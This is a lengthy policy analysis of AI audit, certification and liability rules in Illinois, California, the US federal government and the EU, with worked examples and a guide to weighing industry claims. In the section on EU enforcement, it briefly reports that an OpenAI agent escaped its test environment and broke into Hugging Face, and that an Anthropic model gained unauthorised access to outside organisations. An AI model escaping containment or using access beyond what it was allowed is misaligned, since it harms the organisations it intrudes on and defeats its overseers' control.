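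Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they request access to the report, they again get it "with redactions" under the Act. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected the state to obtain some. METR commented on whether the redactions to Anthropic's sabotage report were reasonable, but the Act doesn't require auditors to do this.

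Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if, for example, it fails to have an audit, publishes a false statement about risk, or fails to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. That is no more than Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit, so the penalty alone might not persuade a developer to pay for a thorough audit.

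A developer that skipped its audit would at least be easy to identify. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the emergency management agency will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can look for an audit report from each company on the list. In New York City, by contrast, outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

### Passing with a weak framework

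The audit's main limit is that developers write much of the standard they are audited against. The Act lists the matters a framework must address but sets no minimum for any of them. One developer might promise not to release a model that, in an outside laboratory's test, gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Another might promise that senior managers will "take test results into account" before a release. An auditor can check the first promise against the laboratory's results, and the developer can fail. The second developer complies as long as its managers discuss the results, even if they then release a dangerous model. Both developers can receive a clean audit report. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness.

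The penalties may make this worse, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to replace firm promises with vague ones. Developers can also change the framework, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The wording appears to allow a developer to relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. An auditor who compared the release with the framework in force at the time of release would find no deviation.

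Supporters can reply that publication puts pressure on developers with weak frameworks. Every large frontier developer has to address the same ten matters, so journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the frameworks. A developer without any threshold for dangerous abilities would stand out, and one that weakened a threshold would have to explain why in public. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a step beyond transparency to independent verification. Transparency and verification can support each other, because comparing companies' promises is more useful once someone has checked that the companies keep them.

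This reply works better for missing promises than for weak ones. Most readers can see that a framework doesn't cover the theft of model weights, but few can tell whether a threshold for help with cyberattacks is too high. Publication also has less effect on companies whose customers care mainly about price and performance.

The ban on misleading statements could give a determined auditor a way to look beyond the developer's framework. It covers a developer's claims about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, and it is in the section that the auditor checks. If a developer announces that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the auditor may have to ask what evidence about the model supports this, even if the framework is vague. However, the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a cautious developer can avoid making strong claims.

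### If federal rules catch up

Illinois lawmakers expected that Congress or a federal agency might adopt similar rules, so Section 17 of the Act lets a developer follow designated federal rules in place of the state's. To be designated by the state's emergency management agency, a federal law, regulation or guidance document must set standards for reporting incidents that are about as strict as the state's or stricter, and must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. It must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting.

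A developer that chooses this route must declare it to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and treats a failure to meet that standard as a violation of the Act. Federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could therefore become binding on a developer that opts into it. The required audits would also cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not.

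### California's registry and verification organisations

California took almost the opposite approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two linked bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or using AI, although CBS News covered the bills under the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

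The enacted text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) creates the *independent verification organization* (IVO), an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide how auditors apply, what criteria they have to meet, and when it can suspend or end a designation. Applicants must describe the tests and methods they propose to use. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. An IVO can lose its designation for reasons that include conflicts of interest, false statements in an audit report and lapses in cybersecurity.

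AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit*. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that measures how many collapsed lungs the X-ray software misses would probably not need to register, unless a state law made its test part of such a control.

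Registration alone is weak evidence of competence. To register, an auditor provides its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services and an outline of its procedures, and pays a fee. It must assign people who collectively have the necessary skills, but it doesn't have to pass an examination first. The registry has to state prominently that California does not endorse the auditors on it. A buyer can use the registration number to identify an auditor and report misconduct, but needs to look to the IVO designation for some judgement of expertise.

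The conflict rules in AB 1405 are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- **Interests:** an auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- **Own work:** it may not audit a system or control that it designed, built or operated for the client.
- **Former employees:** it may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.
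- **Job offers:** nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.

Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing its audit. The final text has no waiting period and only bars them from discussing a job with the client during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a job there can still be lenient. Licensed accountants are exempt from the list if they follow their profession's rules on independence, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

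California's requirements for the audit report are better than Illinois's in one respect, because the auditor must describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that nobody assessed and any material gaps in evidence or access. A reader of an Illinois report has to infer these limits from the section on methods. But a Californian report goes to the client, and neither law requires the client to publish it, so a company could keep a bad report private and hire another auditor.

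| | Illinois | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Must anyone have an audit? | Yes, the largest frontier developers, every year | No |
| What does the audit cover? | The developer's framework and related duties on catastrophic risk | Controls needed for compliance with state law |
| Who may do it? | Anyone competent with no financial interest in the developer | Registered auditors; the state may designate some as IVOs |
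| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The client |
| Who sees the report? | The public, with redactions | The client |
| When does it start? | 2028 | IVO criteria by 2028, registry by 2029 |

Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, up to a year before California's registry opens. They could hire an IVO designated by California if there are any by then, but Illinois doesn't require them to.

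### From immunity to evidence

SB 813 was originally much more generous to AI companies. The March 2025 version would have let California's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have been a complete defence against a claim for damages, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the draft, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), called this "near total immunity".

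To illustrate the problem, the analysis describes a company that buys a certified self-driving program for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from either the developer or the fleet company, because neither meant to kill anyone. A company with a certified product would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since what it found might help to prove intent.

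The committee's staff also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards. Developers would have received the same immunity from a lax certifier as from a strict one, so they would have had reason to choose the lax one. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and estimated that only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise.

Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could update safety standards more quickly. That is a good argument for private standards, but it doesn't explain why an injured person should lose a claim when those standards prove inadequate. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard.

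Lawmakers reduced the legal reward in stages:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect if someone sues the developer for harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | A certificate creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut |
| January 2026 | No special effect; a new state commission would designate IVOs |
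| July 2026 | An audit under a published state standard is evidence but does not decide the case |
| September 2026 (enacted) | The same, for an audit under a standard "identified" under the law; no commission |

Under the final text, the fact that a company was audited under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. The pedestrian's family could now sue both companies. The developer could point to its audit, and the family could answer that the fleet company had noticed the danger. The clause does not require a good result, so the family might also use a critical report against the company that commissioned it.

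Late changes to the bill left a gap in the evidence rule. In the summer of 2026 the bill still required a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that go well beyond it. Lawmakers removed the commission and both sets of standards but kept the rule about audits. The Government Operations Agency must now identify and consider existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, but it doesn't have to approve any of them for use in audits. A court may first have to decide whether a standard that the agency merely considered counts as "identified". Either way, California's rule is much weaker than the safe harbours that some other states offer.

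### Why audit duties kept disappearing

California's legislature tried several times to require AI audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a July analysis of SB 813, earlier versions of four bills required them. One was SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, one concerned AI in health care, and two concerned companion chatbots. None of the four audit requirements became law. New York also dropped an audit requirement from its frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, before enacting it.

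The committee's analysis found a likely explanation for California in a letter from four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. They called the system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked both standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. On this view, lawmakers should first settle who may audit and how. SB 813 and AB 1405 were meant to do that, but TechNet objected to SB 813 because it feared conflicting rules in different states, and the Chamber objected because it doubted that a seven-person commission could judge standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law abolished the commission, which met the Chamber's objection.

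BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued in August 2026 that lawmakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before building a system to govern the verifiers. It also warned that the law might favour particular tests before the science is ready.

Each argument for waiting makes some sense, but together they could delay audits indefinitely. Few people will train as AI auditors until a law requires audits, and legislators won't require audits until there are more auditors. Illinois handles this problem better by starting with a handful of rich companies that can afford scarce experts, and by giving the market about 18 months' notice. California's laws may help later by making auditors easier to find and compare, but registering auditors doesn't create demand for audits.

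In July 2026, two California bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, still required yearly independent audits. In September, Governor Newsom signed a group of laws that restrict chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A company that runs a companion chatbot should read the enacted texts before concluding that California requires no audit.

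Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia has chosen to study IVOs. In its objections to SB 813, TechNet mentions a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI audits, but one draft went further than Illinois. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. A federal centre would have licensed IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have had to engage one twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the IVO would have checked whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its framework was adequate. The second check addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because a developer with a vague framework could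 fail. IVOs would have had access to staff as well as records. The centre would have received their results and could have referred cases to the US attorney general.

By early December, debate had shifted to three other proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The three are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for contracts, but the government would have to compete with those companies to hire experts.

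None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside any of them. Illinois would let developers follow the federal rules instead only if those rules included equally strict independent audits.

Two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the Illinois bill. In June Anthropic also proposed a federal law requiring independent evaluators. They would see the developer's unredacted risk reports, have access to its most capable models and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. Anthropic suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and public or pooled funding so that they would not depend on any one developer. But a bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would have required no licence. Without one, a developer would choose its evaluator with no official check on competence, as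 in Illinois. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

### Voluntary assurance in Britain and Singapore

Britain and Singapore have no general AI statute, and both encourage companies to have their AI systems assessed voluntarily. Britain's plan to build a profession of AI assessors resembles California's approach, but California will also ban unregistered auditors from selling certain audits. Singapore has concentrated on the tests used in assessments, through its AI Verify framework.

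Voluntary schemes can try out methods at low cost, and a test that proves useless does little damage if no law depends on it. But these schemes provide no evidence about companies that don't take part. A British employer that wants an independent audit of a CV tool may therefore have to make the audit a condition of purchase.

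## What legal weight a certificate or audit carries

The law determines what effect a certificate or audit has before a regulator or court. Occasionally the document helps to defeat a claim. More often it affects who has to prove what, or serves as one piece of evidence among many. The table lists these effects from strongest to weakest.

| What the company can show | To whom | What it changes | Who must prove what |
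|---|---|---|---|
| It follows a recognised AI risk framework, and its own review found the violation | A Texas court | Defeats the state's claim | The state proves the violation, and the company proves the defence |
| It followed a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | An EU market surveillance authority | Creates a presumption of conformity | The authority proves that the system breaks the law |
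| It signed the EU code of practice and keeps to it | The AI Office | Provides an accepted way to show compliance | The company shows that it keeps the code's commitments |
| An accredited assessor attested conformity with EU law | An EU market surveillance authority | The authority must take "due account" of it | The company still has to demonstrate conformity |
| Its product met the safety rules | A court in an EU product liability case | Counts as evidence of safety, but is no defence | The injured person proves defect, harm and causation, sometimes with the help of presumptions |
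| It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An EU authority or court | Has no fixed effect | The company explains why the certificate matters |

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from liability if it has taken certain steps. Texas has one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. A violation that can't be fixed may cost the company $80,000 to $200,000.

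The company escapes liability if it discovers the violation itself, in ways that include user feedback, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make the system misbehave) and internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The Act names the generative AI profile of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks.

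ISO/IEC 42001 probably qualifies, although the Act doesn't name it. But a certificate would support only half of the defence. The company would also need dated records showing that its own review found the violation, and it wouldn't have them if it first heard of the problem from the attorney general.

The Texas defence also matters less than it seems, because the Act is narrow. Under the Act, unequal results alone do not prove an intent to discriminate, so an employer whose CV tool shortlists women at 70% of the men's rate has probably not violated it and would not need the defence. The defence does not apply in a federal discrimination case.

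Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given ISO/IEC 42001 more weight. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, intentional or not. A company would have had a defence if it proved that it had found and cured the violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something substantially equivalent.

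That defence never took effect. Lawmakers postponed the Act to 30 June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions that affect them and to explain unfavourable ones. It drops both the general duty of care and the defence, so vendors' claims that a certificate gives legal protection in Colorado are out of date.

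### Do safe harbours make companies more careful?

Supporters of safe harbours point out that a duty of "reasonable care" gives a small company little guidance, and that a company that looks for faults creates documents that a claimant's lawyer can later use against it. A defence for companies that look for faults and fix them removes that reason not to look. Opponents object, as critics of the first draft of California's SB 813 did, that companies will choose the cheapest check and injured people will bear the cost.

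Both can be right, depending on how strict the check is. Suppose a faulty release would do $10 million of harm. Proper testing costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of that harm from 5% to 2%, so it is worth doing because it prevents $300,000 of expected harm. But many injured people never sue, so the company expects to pay for only half the harm it causes.

| Rule | Company's expected cost if it skips the tests | If it tests | What it does | Expected harm without compensation |
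|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $250,000 | $300,000 | Skips | $250,000 |
| Strict safe harbour, which requires the tests | $250,000 | $200,000 | Tests | $200,000 |
| Lax safe harbour, which requires $50,000 of paperwork | $50,000 | $250,000 | Skips | $500,000 |

With these numbers, the strict safe harbour leads the company to test and leaves even the injured slightly better off as a group. The lax safe harbour doubles their uncompensated losses. If every injured person sued and won, the company would test even without a safe harbour, because testing would cost it $400,000 and skipping the tests $500,000. The strict safe harbour would then only take away the injured people's compensation. A safe harbour is therefore easiest to justify where victims rarely notice the harm or can't prove it, and it is justified only if a careless company would fail the check.

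The NIST framework is a poor basis for such a check. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, and its generative AI profile lists about 200 suggested actions for organisations to choose from. A company could substantially comply with the framework and still release the software that misses 30% of collapsed lungs. ISO/IEC 42001 at least involves an outside auditor, but it sets no maximum error rate either.

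Lawmakers can limit the damage by shielding companies from penalties but not from claims for compensation. Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law, for example, protects companies that follow a recognised security framework from punitive damages after a data breach, but customers can still recover their losses. The Texas defence has a similar effect because it applies to a claim by the state. In an ordinary negligence case in the United States, following an industry standard is usually evidence of care that a jury may reject, much like an audit under California's new rule.

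### How an EU authority rebuts a presumption

When a provider relies on a presumption of conformity, the authority has to prove the breach, which it can do in two ways. It can show that the system never followed the standard, so the presumption never arose. Suppose a future standard on accuracy requires separate results for men and women, and the maker of the CV tool tested only the average. The authority could see that from the test file alone. The second way, which is harder, is to show that the system breaks the law even though it followed the standard. The authority might rerun the tool on new CVs, find that it ranks applicants with foreign degrees almost at random, and argue that no such tool has an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the authority then restricts the tool, it has to tell the Commission and the other member states whether it blames shortcomings in the standard. A formal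 objection can lead the Commission to withdraw the standard's citation, and every other provider that relied on the standard would then lose the presumption too.

Authorities can collect such proof by obtaining the documentation and the training and test data, and may see the source code if tests and documents have proved insufficient. The presumption mainly protects a provider against a vague suspicion which an authority has not investigated.

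A test report or certificate from an accredited assessor has a weaker effect when no harmonised standard applies. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation requires authorities to take "due account" of a document attesting conformity with EU product law. They must consider it but may disagree with it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not qualify, because it attests conformity with an international standard, not EU law. An official may still take it as evidence that a company is well run, which could matter when the authority chooses between a warning and a fine.

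### Article 82: a compliant system that is still dangerous

An authority can sometimes act against an AI system without proving a breach. The European Commission's *Article 82* covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to people's health or safety, to fundamental rights or to another public interest. After evaluating the system and consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, the authority orders the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk, and can set a deadline. The provider must correct every affected copy it has supplied in the EU. The authority informs the other member states and the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified.

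Suppose the X-ray software has a valid certificate from a notified body and meets all the requirements, but misses most collapsed lungs in images from one model of portable scanner released after the tests. The vendor can't contest an order under Article 82 by producing its certificate, because the authority already accepts that the software complies. The only dispute is whether the software presents a risk, which the authority has to establish.

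With this article, lawmakers conceded that a system can meet all the legal requirements and still not be safe enough. Any written requirement may miss a hazard, in a toy as much as in software. The EU's 2008 decision on product law, the source of modules A to H, also has a model clause for compliant products that endanger people. But the gap between compliance and safety is probably wider for AI, because the AI Act lets providers set many of the thresholds themselves. A CV-screening tool could meet its maker's own limit for disparity between men and women and still threaten the right to equal treatment.

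Compliance still has value even though an authority can act against a compliant company under Article 82. An order under that article does not mean the provider has broken the law, and the Commission reviews every such measure. The power has also not yet been tested on the CV tool, whose requirements apply only from December 2027.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not go through the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Their developers can use a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all these developers. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold in Illinois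 is ten times as high.

The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, but PYMNTS reports from the Commission's guidelines that signing it creates no "presumption of conformity". Signing does have practical benefits, since the Commission says it will concentrate on checking whether signatories keep to the code. A developer that has not signed must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance through a point-by-point comparison with the code, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), the guidelines also make adherence a relevant factor in setting fines.

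A signature has this value only for the chapters it covers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The phrase "signatory of the EU code" in a brochure is therefore a promise about future conduct that no assessor has checked.

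According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code's appendices in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the code doesn't specify how much access is adequate for a particular test. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exemption could excuse many developers.

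### How the AI Office has treated signatories

During the first year, the Commission promised not to reproach signatories for failing to implement the code fully, as long as they cooperated. The promise ended on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order changes, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes technical talks with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice".

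Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and expected developers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers did not receive the questions on safety and security because officials had already been in close contact with them. Among other things, the Office asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators. Cooperation in the months before seems to have spared some companies a formal request, but it is unclear whether signing the code helped.

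OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole code and are now under close scrutiny. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked more questions, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had since changed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by 6 December. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission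 was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious argument that the Act does not cover their test. The amended Act, in the text from Osborne Clarke, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the companies can reply that they planned a test in a closed environment, and that an accident is not a real-world test. The code can't extend the Act to such a test, because the European Commission states that the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. The AI Office could answer that the duty to assess and reduce a marketed model's risks includes what its developer learns from testing related models. No court has decided the point.

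This episode suggests that signing makes a company's early dealings with the regulator easier but gives it little protection once something goes wrong. Nobody can tell yet whether it will lower a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three campaign groups raise a more basic problem, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including reported computing power and test results. Some of the legal basis for this exists in a regulation in force since 10 August, which sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

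### When an injured person sues in the EU

A patient harmed by a missed collapsed lung will want compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The patient's claim also depends on national law, because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough to give the patient the directive's full protection.

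The patient has to prove three things: that the software was defective, that the patient suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. For someone without access to the software this would often be hopeless, so the directive offers several kinds of help:

- **Disclosure:** once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes a defect.
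- **Breach of a safety rule:** the court presumes a defect if the patient shows that the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- **Obvious malfunction:** the court presumes a defect if the software plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Excessive difficulty:** if the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

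The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions. For instance, if the X-ray software lacked a legally required safeguard, the vendor could still try to prove that the software was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

Under the rule on breaches, proof that the vendor broke a mandatory requirement can establish a defect unless the vendor rebuts it, but proof that the vendor met every requirement establishes much less. The court must take safety requirements into account, but it must still decide whether the software provided the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compliance is a defence under the directive only where the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A vendor could use this defence if the law had forced a dangerous design on it, which is unlikely under an Act that leaves most design choices to the provider. Following a voluntary standard,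 even a harmonised one, would not count, since the vendor was free to do something else.

It makes sense to treat a breach differently from compliance. A breach shows that the vendor fell below a minimum that lawmakers set for everyone's safety, while compliance shows only that it met the minimum. Article 82 already provides for cases where that is not enough. A court assessing a defect must consider any intervention by a safety authority, so an order under Article 82 could help a patient sue over software that complied with the AI Act.

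The AI Act's requirements for medical software apply only from August 2028. Until then, patients will have to rely on breaches of other mandatory rules, mostly those on medical devices. A failure to meet ISO/IEC 42001 triggers no presumption, because the standard is not mandatory.

Audit reports can help or hurt the vendor in these cases. Suppose the auditor recorded, as a minor nonconformity, that nobody had tested updates on images from portable scanners, and the vendor promised to fix this by June. If the patient's injury happened in August and involved a portable scanner, the report may be the best evidence in the case, and the vendor may have to disclose it. Some companies will conclude that they should ask auditors for less, but a vendor that kept no records would find it harder to rebut a presumption, and might face one merely because it could not produce the evidence the court ordered.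 A patient may also consider suing the notified body. After the PIP ruling, whether such a claim can succeed depends on national law.

This directive does not help a woman whom the CV tool rejected, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or lost wages. She would use equality law. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, such as a large gap in shortlisting rates, the employer has to prove that it treated women equally. An audit could help the employer do that, but only if it measured the gap for this tool and these jobs. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so no EU law covers harms that fall between the directive and equality law.

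### Misleading claims about certificates

A certificate can also create liability. Suppose the X-ray vendor uses a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to advertise "ISO-certified accuracy", although no certifier measured the accuracy.

EU consumer law bans companies from displaying a quality mark without authorisation, falsely claiming that a private or public body has approved a product, or falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. An authority need not show that any of these claims misled anyone. The bans protect only consumers, so a hospital would have to rely on national rules against misleading advertising between businesses, or on its contract with the vendor. Its position would be much stronger if the contract specified the certificate's scope, version and expiry date, because it would then only have to prove that the vendor had not delivered a certificate matching those terms.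 Complying with the AI Act would not excuse a misleading advertisement, because the Act leaves other EU law on consumer protection and product safety intact.

Providers also risk fines under the AI Act for giving false or misleading information to a notified body or an authority. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower.

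In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. It must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Certifiers can be liable as well as their clients. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites that met its standards, and it told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. The seals stayed on the websites throughout, so visitors could not tell which companies TRUSTe had reviewed.

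TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its reviews. The payment was less than $200 for each missed check, which may well be less than the check would have cost. An AI certifier could also profit from skipping its surveillance audits unless regulators set penalties well above the savings.

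## Checking what industry reports claim for audits and certificates

The US Federal Trade Commission could test TRUSTe's claim about its privacy seals by counting the yearly checks TRUSTe had skipped. Industry reports on AI audits and certificates are usually harder to check. An author may describe a company's procedures and then draw conclusions about how safe its products are or how much customers trust them, although evidence about the procedures supports neither conclusion.

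### Sorting claims by what they assert

Each kind of claim needs its own kind of evidence, so it helps to decide first what a sentence asserts.

| What the claim asserts | What would support it | A weaker substitute to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A process exists | An audit report with its scope, sample and open nonconformities | A policy document |
| A system performs well | Test results for the version on sale, on representative cases, with a pass mark set beforehand | A certificate for the company's management system |
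| A system or company obeys a law | Evidence for each article that applies, or a legal rule that accepts the document as proof | A standard with the law's name in its title |
| Customers trust the system more | A comparison of similar buyers who did and did not see the certificate | A survey in which people say AI worries them |
| Assessment complements the law, or makes it unnecessary | A record of how companies and regulators behaved with and without the scheme | A statement that the author supports regulation |

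Once the reader has found the evidence, the next step is to rewrite the claim to include only what the evidence supports. Google's sentence about ISO 42001 and Gemini, for example, would be reduced to the statement that a certifier had approved how Google manages its AI work. If the narrower claim would not affect the decision to buy, the reader needs a different document.

An author's commercial interest helps show which claims to check first. Certifiers and accountants earn more when companies buy assessments, so they benefit from laws that require them. AI developers pay for assessments and would have less control over compulsory ones. Neither interest makes a claim false, and auditors often know best how audits go wrong.

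### Claims that assessment builds trust

EY writes in its policy paper that its teams "can build confidence in AI across businesses, governments and entire societies" by assessing AI systems. The paper's figures show why people might want reassurance. In EY's own survey, 58% of respondents were concerned that organisations fail to hold themselves accountable for negative uses of AI. The OECD counted 32 AI incidents in November 2022 and a monthly average of 614 by January 2025, though some of that rise may reflect wider use of AI and more press attention. These figures don't show that assessments increase confidence or prevent incidents.

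EY says that assessments can promote confidence if they are properly designed and qualified providers carry them out. These conditions are reasonable, but they make the claim almost impossible to refute, because a defender could blame any failed assessment on poor design.

Ducouret and Iranfar (2025) write in *From regulation to innovation*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, that "certification proves trust in practice". Iranfar works for CertX, a certification body, but the article doesn't explain what CertX does. The article cites unnamed surveys in which 77% of executives said that regulatory uncertainty affects their decisions and 74% had paused at least one AI project in the past year because of risk. The surveys don't show that a certificate would have restarted any of those projects.

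Under the heading "Certification in practice", Ducouret and Iranfar then describe four cases:

- Researchers used explanation tools and reliability checks on software that classifies skin lesions.
- Mercedes-Benz worked with German regulators from an early stage and won approval for its Drive Pilot system to drive itself at 95 km/h.
- A project called ZeroDefectWeld showed that AI can find faults in X-ray images of welds.
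- Microsoft updated its contracts and policies, and signed a set of voluntary pledges called the EU AI Pact.

None of these is a voluntary certificate. Only the Mercedes-Benz case involves a decision by an outside body, a regulator. It is better evidence for talking to regulators early than for buying a certificate, but it is weak evidence for either because there is no comparison company.

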